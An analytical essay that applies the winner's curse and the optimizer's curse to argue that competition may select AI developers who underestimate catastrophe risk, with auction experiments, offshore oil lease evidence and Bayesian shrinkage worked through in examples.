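# The winner's curse and the selection of AI leaders who underestimate catastrophe risk

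## The argument and its premises

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence disagree about how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe. According to one argument in AI governance, the developers who think the risk is smallest spend the most and release their systems soonest, so competition produces leaders who underestimate the risk even if developers' estimates are correct on average. The argument is based on the winner's curse, a result in auction theory that the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the value of the prize.

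Suppose five developers face the same true risk of 20 per cent, which none of them can observe. Each studies the evidence honestly but gets the risk somewhat wrong. Each then spends $40 billion minus $1 billion for every percentage point of risk it estimates.

| Developer | Estimate of the risk | Error | Investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8% | −12 points | $32 billion |
| B | 15% | −5 points | $25 billion |
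| C | 20% | 0 | $20 billion |
| D | 25% | +5 points | $15 billion |
| E | 32% | +12 points | $8 billion |

The estimates average exactly 20 per cent, so the developers are right on average. But A, which puts the risk at 8 per cent, spends the most, and the average weighted by spending is only 16.6 per cent. None of the developers is greedy or careless, and all five would spend the same amount if they held the same beliefs about the risk. If the example were rerun with new errors, a different developer would probably lead, but it would almost certainly be one that underestimated the risk.

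*Catastrophe risk* is the probability that developing or deploying an advanced AI system causes a civilisation-scale disaster. A developer's *risk estimate* is its own judgment of that probability, and its *error* is the estimate minus the true probability. In economics, a *common value* is a quantity that is the same for every competitor but that each can only estimate, like the 20 per cent here. The *frontier* means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few developers who build them. A *selection effect* is a difference between the leaders and the whole group caused by how the leaders came to lead.

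### The five premises

1. Catastrophe risk is largely common to all developers, and their estimates of it contain independent errors.
2. Lower estimates lead to more investment and earlier deployment.
3. Investment and deployment decide who leads.
4. Developers do not correct for this selection.
5. Nothing removes the underestimators before their error matters.

If all five premises hold, the developers at the frontier will tend to underestimate catastrophe risk, especially when there are more developers or their estimates are noisier. The argument does not establish whether the risk is large. If the true risk is 1 per cent, the leader will tend to estimate it at less than 1 per cent, and that error may not matter much.

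The argument needs the probability of a catastrophe to be common, as well as the harm, so premise 1 holds only if A's system and B's system are about equally likely to go wrong. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks), assumes that a catastrophe would fall on winner and loser alike. This makes the harm common, but it is not enough reason to grant premise 1, because the probability could still depend on who wins. If A has found a better safety method, 8 per cent may be the correct figure for A, and A's lead would be good news.

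There is some reason to think the probability of catastrophe is shared across developers. Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), pointed out that AI systems built from the same template might all contain the same flaw. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), likewise treats the difficulty of making such systems safe as something that would link developers' prospects. The developers' errors, however, are probably not fully independent, because developers read the same papers and run similar tests. Selection has no effect on the part of the error they share. If all five estimates were ten points too low, the leader's would be wrong by those ten points plus its own individual error.

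Under Premise 2, a player's caution depends on what it believes. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), another formal race model, includes a parameter for how productive safety spending is. A player who believes the parameter is high expects a small investment to reduce the risk of disaster. The model uses this belief to measure how safety-conscious a player is, so one player can be less cautious than another without caring any less about disaster.

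The *Strategic Preemption* model gives a reason to doubt this premise. When the winner takes everything and a catastrophe would spare nobody, the catastrophe cancels out of each player's comparison between moving now and waiting, so the players race however large it is. If real developers reason this way, one who puts the risk at 32 per cent will spend as much as one who puts it at 8, and the race will not select for low estimates. But this reasoning seems unlikely to extend to the decision to start an AI company, when there is no lead to defend.

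For premise 3, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* offers a simple mechanism in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and speed raises a firm's chance of finishing first. Bostrom gives the example of a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test once the rest of the system works. In a close race, a team that spends those six months may lose the lead to a team that doesn't.

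Premise 3 fails when spending more and moving faster don't give a lab a lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an idealised case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can get ahead, and the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together. The premise also fails if talent or early access to chips determines which lab leads and neither is related to risk estimates. The leader's estimate is then a random draw from the group's, so its error averages zero like everyone else's.

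Premise 4 is that developers don't revise their risk estimates in light of their competitors' restraint. If A is outspending four competitors who have seen much the same evidence, it could ask why they are holding back and raise its own estimate of the risk. Economists call the equivalent adjustment in an auction *shading*, where a bidder bids lower to allow for what winning would reveal. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* assumes that each player knows exactly what the others believe and still acts on its own belief. A real developer might be right to do the same if it had good grounds for thinking itself better informed, but a developer that underestimates the risk will often think it has such grounds.

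As for premise 5, ordinary markets do penalize some kinds of optimism. An insurer that underprices flood coverage loses money when floods come, and may go out of business. Carlsmith makes a similar point that if nobody could build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would avoid flying rather than crash constantly. Both cases depend on failures small enough to survive and learn from, which a developer doesn't get if its first serious failure is the catastrophe itself.

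Bostrom adds that optimism might last longer about safety than about anything else. Developers get plenty of objective feedback on what their systems can do but much less on whether they are safe, so it is presumably easier to fool oneself about safety. Smaller accidents could still correct some of this optimism. Carlsmith thinks such warnings are plausible but calls it overoptimistic to rely on them, partly because some actors would continue anyway, either because they estimate the risk to be lower or because they are more willing to take risks.

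### The expected extreme of several estimates

How far the lowest of several estimates falls below the truth depends on one quantity from statistics. Take *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each draw averages zero, but the largest of them does not. Write *m*ₙ for the expected value of the largest:

*m*ₙ = *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

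Here φ is the height of the bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single draw falls below *x*. The formula follows because any one of the *n* draws can be the largest, with that draw equal to *x* and the other *n* − 1 below it.

The expected maximum of two draws can be calculated by hand, but most larger values of *n* require a computer. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average of two standard normal draws has an expected value of zero. Their difference is normal with standard deviation √2, so the expected size of the gap is 2/√π. The expected maximum is half of that, 1/√π, or about 0.56.

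| Number of draws (*n*) | Expected largest draw (*m*ₙ) | Chance that at least one draw is below zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 96.9% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 1.87 | over 99.99% |

The bell curve is symmetric, so the smallest of *n* draws averages −*m*ₙ. If each developer's risk estimate is the true risk *r* plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the lowest of the *n* estimates averages *r* − *m*ₙσ. With a true risk of 20 per cent, five developers and a σ of 10 percentage points, that is 20 − 11.6, or 8.4 per cent. The last column of the table gives the chance that the lowest estimate falls below the true risk.

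This can happen even if no developer's method is biased. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) analyzes the same quantity in a more general setting, where several candidates of equal merit receive random scores and an observer looks at the best one. On average, the best score is higher than the candidates' true level, and because the candidates are equal, only selection can explain the difference.

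The formula gives an upper limit on the gap because it assumes that the developer with the lowest estimate always leads. The weaker the link between estimates and leadership, the smaller the gap. Noise in the estimates affects the gap more than the number of developers does. Doubling σ doubles the gap, while going from five developers to ten widens it by only a third.

Extra developers can also do harm by making each lab race harder, as they do in *Prizes, Shared Hazard*. In that paper's illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research spending. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* also finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms raises the risk. Adding developers might therefore increase the true risk while lowering the leader's estimate of it.

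### Who has made the argument

Carlsmith comes close to the whole argument in section 5.3.2 of the report, which concerns how many actors can build dangerous systems. As more actors gain this ability, it becomes more likely that some will be overconfident about their systems' safety or dismissive of the harm. Others may tolerate more risk, or care more about profit than about harm to society. In a footnote, Carlsmith suggests an analogy with the winner's curse. However, only overconfidence and dismissiveness are errors of estimation, so the analogy is also being applied to differences in values, which have no counterpart in the auction story.

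The next paragraph is about leadership. If spending on safety comes at the expense of capabilities, actors who invest less in safety and take more risks may scale up their systems faster. The most powerful systems could then increasingly end up "in the hands of the least cautious and socially responsible actors".

Carlsmith has several reservations about the argument. Cautious actors might respond by cutting back on safety themselves, which would make everyone less careful and the leaders less distinctive. Responsible actors may also have better access to talent and resources. Similar dynamics plausibly apply in many industries, so what happens in AI is an empirical question. Drug companies, for example, compete hard to be first without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation and legal liability set a minimum standard.

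The reservation about talent has a history. Scott Alexander, in the blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), imagined a race between a careful Dr. Good and a careless Dr. Amoral. Amoral wins any fair fight, because building an AI is quicker if one skips the years of testing. Alexander's hope was that the fight would be unfair, with the smartest researchers all joining Dr. Good. (The post argues that open-source AI destroys this hope, since Amoral can download whatever Good publishes. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard* full openness slows the race, but there it covers every lab.)

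Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, reject the idea that reckless companies will be incompetent. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they cite Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Both remain among the largest firms in their industries. These examples show that cutting corners need not ruin a firm, but they are weak evidence that it helps a firm to lead, because examples chosen from the largest firms leave out the corner-cutters that failed.

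Alexander's race selects for indifference, but an older version of the argument selects for misjudgment, which is closer to the argument here. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), Yudkowsky described a "selection effect" in which AGI research attracted people who failed to grasp how difficult AGI was, while researchers who knew their own limits went into mainstream AI and prospered. But the people drawn to AGI misjudged the difficulty of the task rather than the risk of catastrophe, and they were in no position to lead. Yudkowsky called them harmless as individuals and worried only about what they might achieve collectively. In this case, something like premise 2 held but premise 3 did not.

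By 2025 both were in place. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that people who really understood the threat did not start AI companies, and that those who did start them had somehow convinced themselves that things would be fine. They add that it is unsurprising for the head of a bold startup to overestimate the chance of success, since such people are more likely to try. This directly describes a selection effect at the founding of companies. Unlike the argument from premises 1 to 5, it comes from writers who think nearly everyone's estimate of the risk is too low, and they offer it alongside other explanations, including money, status and a professional culture that has grown used to extreme risks.

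Yudkowsky and Soares base this claim mostly on personal acquaintance, having spoken to many of the eventual lab leaders beforehand. They also quote an awkward exception. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. They suspect that many who spoke this way in 2015 had not really absorbed what they were saying. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test, because a founder's low estimate of the risk counts as confirmation while a high one can be discounted as not really meant.

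In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the competitive part of the argument to states, warning that a contest between the United States and China to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom on safety. The forum post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* argues that a company can behave in ways that virtually all its employees would oppose, and lists selective hiring of people with biased beliefs as one of the mechanisms. Such selection could operate even at a company whose founders had judged the risk correctly.

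## The winner's curse in auctions

The idea that competition can select the most mistaken competitor comes from the oil industry. In the early 1960s Atlantic Refining, an American oil company, won nearly every drilling lease it bid for at a sale in the Gulf of Mexico. It had overbid, and its budget suffered for a couple of years. Ed Capen, then a geophysicist at the company, later described the aftermath in AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists. Before the next sale, the geologists lowered their estimates of the chance of success, the geophysicists shrank the targets, and the research department cut roughly another 30 per cent. The bids were then so low that Atlantic bought nothing.

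In 1971 Capen and his colleagues Robert Clapp and William Campbell published an explanation of why the industry was earning so little offshore. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, quotes their remark that, leaving aside the years before 1950 when land was cheap, the Gulf had "paid off at something less than the local credit union". Capen and his colleagues blamed the way auctions choose winners. Companies' estimates of a tract's value vary widely and the highest bid wins, so a company tends to win the tracts it overvalues and lose the ones it undervalues. Its estimates can be right on average across all the tracts it bids for and still be too high for the ones it wins. A later mathematical paper, *On Competitive Bidding*, confirmed this hypothesis in a more general model.

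The three engineers also showed how widely bids varied. Among serious competitors, the highest bid for a tract was commonly five to ten times the lowest, and sometimes a hundred times. In the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. The winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77 per cent of the tracts, and at least four times as much on 26 per cent. As Thaler says, these figures do not prove that anyone acted irrationally. Some companies may have bid low in the hope that nobody else would bid.

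### The common-value model

In the standard model, each of *n* bidders sees an estimate *x*ᵢ = *V* + *e*ᵢ, where *V* is the common value and the error *e*ᵢ averages zero. If all the bidders follow the same rule and bid more when their estimates are higher, the bidder with the largest error wins. A bidder's errors average zero over all the items it bids for, but its error on each item it wins is the largest of *n*, so its errors on those items average more than zero.

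Suppose five companies bid for a tract worth $100 million. Each company's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere from $70 million to $130 million. On average, five such estimates divide that range into six equal parts, so a typical set is $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million. Each company wants a profit of $10 million.

| Company | Estimate | Bid with profit margin only | Bid with profit margin and shading |
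| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | $80 million | $70 million | $50 million |
| Q | $90 million | $80 million | $60 million |
| R | $100 million | $90 million | $70 million |
| S | $110 million | $100 million | $80 million |
| T | $120 million | $110 million | $90 million |

If the companies subtract only their profit margin, T pays $110 million for a tract worth $100 million. It expected to make $10 million and loses $10 million instead. Over many auctions like this one, each company wins a fifth of the tracts and overestimates those by $20 million on average. Its estimates for the other tracts are $5 million too low on average, so its errors average zero overall.

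T could have avoided the loss by asking, before it bid, what the tract would be worth if its estimate were the highest of the five. When errors can be as large as ε in either direction, the highest of *n* estimates exceeds the true value by an average of ε(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which here is $20 million. If T has no other information about the tract, it should subtract $20 million from its estimate before it subtracts anything for profit. This correction is called shading, and the last column of the table includes it. T still wins, pays $90 million and makes the $10 million it wanted.

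These lower bids also form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no company can expect to do better by changing its bid while the others keep to theirs. If T bid slightly more, it would win slightly more often, but the higher price would cancel the gain. So in the model, rational bidders make money on average when they win. Systematic losses would suggest that bidders are not shading their bids enough.

The correction grows with the number of bidders. In this example it is $10 million with two bidders and about $24.5 million with ten. Many people expect the opposite, because a bidder facing more rivals has to bid more aggressively to win. In AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, the economist John Kagel advises oil companies to shade their bids a little more once there are more than two or three bidders. Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote that a company should feel "ill" about winning against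 50 others.

If every bidder shades by the same amount, the most optimistic bidder still wins, but it pays less because it no longer acts on its unadjusted estimate. T made the largest error in both columns.

### Laboratory auctions

Max Bazerman and William Samuelson tested the idea on business students at Boston University. In 48 sealed-bid auctions, they sold the value of jars of coins or paper clips, each worth $8. They also asked the students to estimate each jar's value and paid $2 for the best guess in each class. The guesses were too low, averaging $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so the average winner lost about $2.

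The students underestimated the jars' value on average, but the winners still overpaid. AI developers could similarly overestimate catastrophe risk on average and still have a leader that underestimates it. But Kagel (2003) points out in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* that a few grossly inflated bids had a large effect on the average winning bid. The students also got no feedback between auctions, so the result may not hold for people who have had a chance to learn.

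Kagel and Dan Levin therefore ran auctions in series. They drew the value at random from a known range and gave each participant an estimate within a known distance of it, as in the example above. After each auction, participants saw all the bids, all the estimates and the true value. They started with a cash balance, usually about $10, and had to stop bidding if they lost it all.

| Participants | Average profit per auction | Equilibrium prediction |
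| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced, first nine auctions | −$2.57 | $1.90 |
| Moderately experienced, 3–4 bidders | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| Moderately experienced, 6–7 bidders | −$0.54 | $4.82 |

The beginners made a profit in only 17 per cent of their auctions, and 41 per cent of them went bankrupt. The experienced bidders did reasonably well in small groups but suffered from the curse again in larger ones. They bid more aggressively when they had more rivals, the mistake Kagel warned oil companies about. They seem to have learned how much to bid against three opponents without understanding why that amount worked.

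Professional experience did not help much either. In a similar experiment, construction managers, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better than students. The experimenters, Kagel and Levin among them, suggested that the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked in their own trade but not in an unfamiliar auction.

Hansen and Lott proposed a different explanation for the losses. Participants could not lose more than their starting balance, so overbidding might have been a sensible gamble. Kagel and Levin replied that almost all the balances were large enough to make overbidding unprofitable. Lind and Plott then ran auctions in which bankruptcy was almost impossible and found much the same overbidding.

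Practice helps slowly, if at all, when the winner's curse is less obvious. Thaler describes a game in which a student offers to buy a company. Each share is worth between $0 and $100 to the current owners, with every value equally likely, and 50 per cent more to the buyer. The owners know the value and accept any offer that at least matches it. An offer of $60 a share therefore succeeds only when the shares are worth $60 or less to the owners, or $30 on average. Those shares are worth an average of $45 to the buyer, who loses $15 on average. Every positive offer loses money on average for the same reason. Of 69 business students who played 20 rounds for money, with feedback after each, only five learned to offer $1 or less.

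The most experienced participants in Kagel and Levin's auctions eventually overcame the worst of the curse. They made money on average and rarely bid more than an item was worth to its winner. But they still bid too aggressively and earned much less than the equilibrium profit, even though they got faster and clearer feedback than companies usually do.

### Evidence from offshore leases

Early studies of real oil leases seemed to support Capen and his colleagues, but the case for industry-wide losses depends heavily on the discount rate. Thaler cites a study by Walter Mead and two co-authors of 1,223 leases issued in the Gulf of Mexico between 1954 and 1969. It discounted future income at 12.5 per cent a year and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Sixty-two per cent of the leases were dry, and only 22 per cent made a profit. *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*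 (Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, 1987) used a rate of 5 per cent after inflation and found an average profit of $1.63 million per lease, in 1972 dollars.

The same study found better evidence of selection by comparing the tracts companies won with all the tracts they bid for. If each company had won every tract it bid for, at the price it offered, the average profit would have been $3.76 million, more than twice the actual figure. Twelve of the 18 companies and groups would also have earned more by cutting all their bids by a fixed percentage. On tracts in new areas with seven or more bidders, the winners lost money on average. This may have been the winner's curse, or the companies may just not have known how many rivals they would face.

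Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the bidders. They studied 1,260 tracts off Texas and Louisiana that received bids between 1954 and 1970, and worked out what each had been worth from production records up to 1991. They focused on the 12 companies and consortia that bid most often. For each size of bid, they compared the average value of all tracts that received a bid of that size with the average value of the tracts that such a bid won.

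The difference was $2.73 million on tracts with up to six potential bidders and $6.13 million on tracts with more, in 1982 dollars. Confusingly, many economists call this difference the winner's curse even when bidders fully allow for it. Most of the large companies did allow for it. On the more competitive tracts, they bid roughly a third of what the tracts they won turned out to be worth on average. Their profits were about the same there as on the less competitive tracts, and the data were inconsistent with a model in which companies ignored what they could infer from winning.

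There were exceptions. Companies that made large bids on the less competitive tracts seem to have overestimated their value. Texaco bid more than the tracts were worth on average, whether its bids were small or large. But most of the evidence suggests that large, experienced companies can learn to correct for selection, at least when the stakes are high and the same kind of auction recurs.

Even then, the correction can be hard to keep up inside a company. Capen's strategy was to bid about 30 per cent of the estimated value, depending on the competition and the uncertainty. According to Capen, many managers disliked this because they would rather buy leases than maximise profit. The results often took five to ten years to arrive, and by then the people responsible had moved on. A geologist in Houston told Kagel about a company whose bidding department had cut its bids so far that it was winning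 very few auctions. The geologists wanted to drill, so they raised their estimates.

A company that shades its bids when its rivals do not will also win very little. Thaler suggests that its best response may be to explain the winner's curse to the rivals so that they lower their bids too. Atlantic's head of research saw this advantage in publishing the 1971 paper and called it "legalized collusion". Kagel notes that this is one reason to be sceptical of oil companies' complaints about the curse, since the complaints could help bring bids down.

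### How AI development differs from an auction

In the AI argument, a low estimate of catastrophe risk leads a developer to commit more, just as a high estimate of an oil tract's value leads a company to bid more. The statistics of selection are the same in both cases. But AI development differs from an auction in several ways, some of which strengthen the argument and some of which weaken it.

In an auction, the seller gives the item to the highest bidder, but AI development has no seller and no rule that makes the biggest spender the leader. This weakens premise 3, which is true by definition in an auction but needs evidence in AI. Even in an auction, the bidder with the highest estimate does not always win. In Kagel and Levin's experiments, that bidder won about 60 per cent of auctions among beginners and 63 to 75 per cent of those among more experienced bidders. The rest went to people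 who bid more aggressively on lower estimates.

An oil company can overestimate a tract by half and still profit if it pays little enough, but a developer that underestimates catastrophe risk cannot protect itself by spending less to become the leader. It would have to slow down, spend more on safety or hold back its system. The oil under a tract is also the same whoever wins it, whereas a developer that thinks the risk is small will probably take fewer precautions, which could raise the risk. This weakens premise 1, because the risk is then not fully common to all developers, but it makes an underestimate at the frontier more dangerous.

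Losing bidders in an oil auction pay nothing for the tract, only for seismic surveys, and Hendricks and colleagues put the typical cost of an area-wide survey at about $2 million per company. AI developers bear the full cost of their investment whether or not they lead. A developer with a low risk estimate may therefore stay out if it doubts that it can keep up, which weakens premise 2. But premise 4 becomes more plausible, because a developer may discover how cautious its rivals are only after it has spent most of the money. Stopping would then save only the remaining cost, while the reward for leading has not shrunk.

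An oil tract usually goes to one company or consortium, but several AI developers can be at the frontier at once. In the five-company example, the winner overestimated the tract's value by $20 million, while the top two overestimated it by an average of $15 million and the top three by an average of $10 million. Premise 3 therefore implies a smaller average error when more developers are at the frontier. This is less reassuring if any one of those developers could cause a catastrophe on its own.

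A bidder that fails to shade loses its own money, which gives it a reason to learn to shade. An AI catastrophe would harm everyone, and no company could pay for more than a tiny part of the damage. Hansen and Lott's objection therefore applies more strongly to AI developers than to laboratory bidders, since a developer cannot lose more than it has. This limit supports premise 4, because a developer gains less from correcting its estimate if others would bear most of the harm from an error. But it also weakens premise 2, because if developers ignore harm to others, their risk estimates may have little effect on how much they invest.

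AI developers can also see some of what their rivals are doing. In this respect, AI development is less like a sealed-bid auction than an English auction, where the price rises in public and bidders can see when others drop out. Kagel reports that inexperienced participants lost less in English auctions. In one set of auctions with four bidders, the average loss was $0.58, compared with $2.13 under sealed bids. With seven bidders, it was $1.87, compared with $3.85. Seeing what rivals do therefore weakens premise 4 but does not remove it. It may also help AI developers less than it helped these participants, because a laboratory bidder who dropped out had presumably seen a low estimate, while an AI developer that holds back may be worried about catastrophe or may just be short of money or chips.

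The largest difference is probably that bidders in auctions can learn from their mistakes. Participants in the laboratory could lose a few dollars and bid more carefully next time, and bankruptcy removed many of those who did not. Oil companies could compare what they had paid with what they found over many sales. An irreversible catastrophe would give AI developers no second chance, which strengthens premises 4 and 5. Ordinary business failure would not reliably remove developers who underestimate the risk either, since a developer can go bankrupt for reasons unrelated to its view of the risk.

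## The optimizer's curse and the limits of adjusting one's own estimate

Selection can act on several estimates made by one person, just as it acts on the estimates of different bidders in an auction. Suppose an executive estimates the value of several investments without bias and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, that investment will be worth less than the executive expected. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper.

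Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces the proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The executive chooses option P, and B is the option with the highest true value. P's estimate is at least as high as B's, or the executive would have chosen B. P's true value is no higher than B's, so P's overestimate is at least as large as B's. B's overestimate averages zero, so P's averages zero or more, and more than zero if there is any chance that errors will lead the executive to the wrong option.

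In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 standard deviations. The LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a disappointment of about two standard deviations for 30 options.

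Options with equal true values are the worst case, because their estimates differ only through error. Smith and Winkler also spaced the three true values evenly and varied the distance between them, measured in standard deviations of the error.

| Distance between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
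| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. An error in their original simulation had made the curse look much weaker, with a disappointment of only 0.22 at a distance of 1.

Errors that all the estimates share also weaken the curse, because they have little effect on which option looks best. They weaken selection between developers for the same reason.

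### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, which is a judgment, made before seeing the estimates, of how the true values are likely to be distributed. Suppose the true values are normally distributed with mean μ₀ and standard deviation τ, and the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. After seeing an estimate *x*, the chooser should expect the option to be worth

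*wx* + (1 − *w*)μ₀, where *w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it moves each estimate towards the prior mean. The noisier the estimate, the smaller *w* is and the further the estimate moves.

Suppose that investments of a certain kind are worth $50 million on average, with a standard deviation of $10 million. An analyst values a mine at $80 million and a warehouse at $65 million. The standard deviation of the error is $20 million for the mine and $5 million for the warehouse. The mine's weight is 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2, so its shrunk value is $56 million. The warehouse's weight is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8, so its shrunk value is $62 million. The warehouse is therefore the better choice, even though the analyst valued the mine at $15 million more.

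*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that a chooser who picks the option with the highest shrunk estimate is not disappointed on average. Each shrunk estimate is the average true value of that option given everything the chooser has seen. The choice depends only on these estimates, so it adds no information that would change that average.

This works only if the prior is correct. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, simulated 100,000 true values with noisy measurements and selected the 932 most striking results. With the correct prior, 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in 95 per cent of the selected cases. With a flat prior, which treats every value as equally likely beforehand, the intervals contained it in only 65 per cent.

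A company that runs thousands of experiments can estimate a prior from its own records. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) does this for product tests at Meta. Nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by advanced AI, so a developer's prior for catastrophe risk rests largely on judgment.

### Selection among options and selection among developers

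Even a developer with the correct prior cannot remove the selection effect by shrinking its own estimate. To see why, compare two situations in which the numbers are the same. In one, a single developer estimates the risks of five different systems and picks the system with the lowest estimate. In the other, five developers estimate one risk that they all share, and the developer with the lowest estimate leads. In both, true risks average 20 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points, and so do the errors around the truth, except that they average zero. The weight *w* is therefore 0.5, and the correct shrinkage moves every estimate halfway to 20 per cent. (Real risks cannot be negative, so the normal distribution is only an approximation here.)

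| Average over many repetitions | One developer, five systems | Five developers, one shared risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest estimate | 3.6% | 8.4% |
| Lowest estimate after shrinkage | 11.8% | 14.2% |
| True risk | 11.8% | 20% |

Shrinkage works perfectly for the single developer. The chosen system's estimate is low partly because of error and partly because the system really is safer than the others, and the formula allows for both. The five developers, however, are all estimating the same number, so the differences between their estimates are entirely error. Shrinkage reduces the leader's average error from *m*ₙσ to *wm*ₙσ (here, from 11.6 points to 5.8), but the leader still underestimates the risk on average.

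The leader's calculation is correct. If developer A's estimate is 8 per cent, it should adjust this to 14 per cent, because the true risk averages 14 per cent across all the cases where A's estimate is 8. But A leads only when the other four developers have higher estimates, and in those cases the true risk averages more than 14 per cent. If A had already used all five estimates, it would learn nothing new from finding that its own was the lowest. *Bayesian Estimation in Common-Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* describes the same problem for a bidder who adjusts its own estimate correctly but still bids too much because it ignores what it would learn from winning.

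Statisticians have disagreed about whether selection should affect a Bayesian's conclusions. Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that it should not, because those conclusions already account for all the data. Yekutieli replied with an example about students. Their true ability averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and their observed ability includes an error with the same standard deviation. Colleges admit everyone whose observed ability is above zero. A professor whose student has an observed ability of 1 should predict a true ability of 0.5, which is ordinary shrinkage.

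But if each student, however weak, could retake the test until the result was above zero, a result of 1 would be much weaker evidence of ability, and the right prediction would be 0.10. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) attributes the difference to what varies before selection. The professor's class comes from drawing many students and keeping those who pass, whereas the retakes keep one student's ability fixed and draw new results until one passes.

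Mudd and colleagues draw the same distinction for product tests. If a company tests many different changes and launches those that pass, shrinkage is enough. If it tests one change repeatedly and counts only the tests that the change passed, it needs a further correction. Developers who estimate a shared risk are in much the same position as the company that keeps testing one change, because the estimate that matters most is the most favourable of several estimates of the same risk.

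### Choosing what looks safest inside one developer

A single developer can be subject to the optimizer's curse. If it compares several training methods or release candidates and picks the one that looks safest, it will tend to overestimate how safe its choice is. The same happens if its staff draft several arguments that a system is safe and management relies on the most convincing one.

*SAGE* (2026), which describes a method for improving the prompts given to language models, gives figures for a similar case, though for retention rather than safety. The measured gains of the winning prompts added up to 29.4 per cent, a total the paper calls "optimistically biased". The true effects of the changes had an estimated standard deviation of 1.88 points, and the typical error in measuring them was 3.05 points, which makes *w* about 0.28. The average effect was a gain of 1.02 per cent, so a prompt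 with a measured gain of 6 per cent should be expected to produce only about 2.4 per cent.

The curse makes the estimate of the result too optimistic, but the choice itself may be perfectly sensible, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). *Valuing Winners* (2026) similarly separates finding the best option from estimating how good it is, and finds that the right correction depends on which the decision-maker cares about. If a developer has tested ten candidates equally well, the one that looks safest is still the best bet. But the developer also has to decide whether that candidate is safe enough to release, and the unadjusted estimate is too favourable for that decision.

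This error adds to the one caused by selection between developers. Suppose five developers each have a general error about AI risk, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each also compares ten equally risky candidates and makes a separate error about each, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Picking the candidate that looks safest lowers a developer's estimate by 4.6 points on average, so even the average developer underestimates the risk. If the developer with the lowest final estimate leads, its general error lowers the estimate by roughly 11.6 points more. If the true risk is 20 per cent, the leader's estimate would average less than 4 per cent.

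A developer does not need to know the prior to remove the error that comes from choosing among candidates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes the standard method in machine learning, which is to choose a model using one set of data and judge it using another. The second set played no part in the choice, so errors in it are as likely to count against the chosen model as for it. However, splitting the data leaves the developer with less to choose with. The method also would not help with an error that affects both sets, such as too much confidence that a system which behaves well in testing will behave well after release. Selection between developers can favour this kind of error.

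### Whether selection inflates estimates of AI risk

The optimizer's curse can also be used to argue that people who worry about AI are overestimating the risk, as the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026) does in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Researchers who compare threats to humanity's survival have to estimate very uncertain probabilities, so the threat they rank highest is likely to be one they have overestimated.

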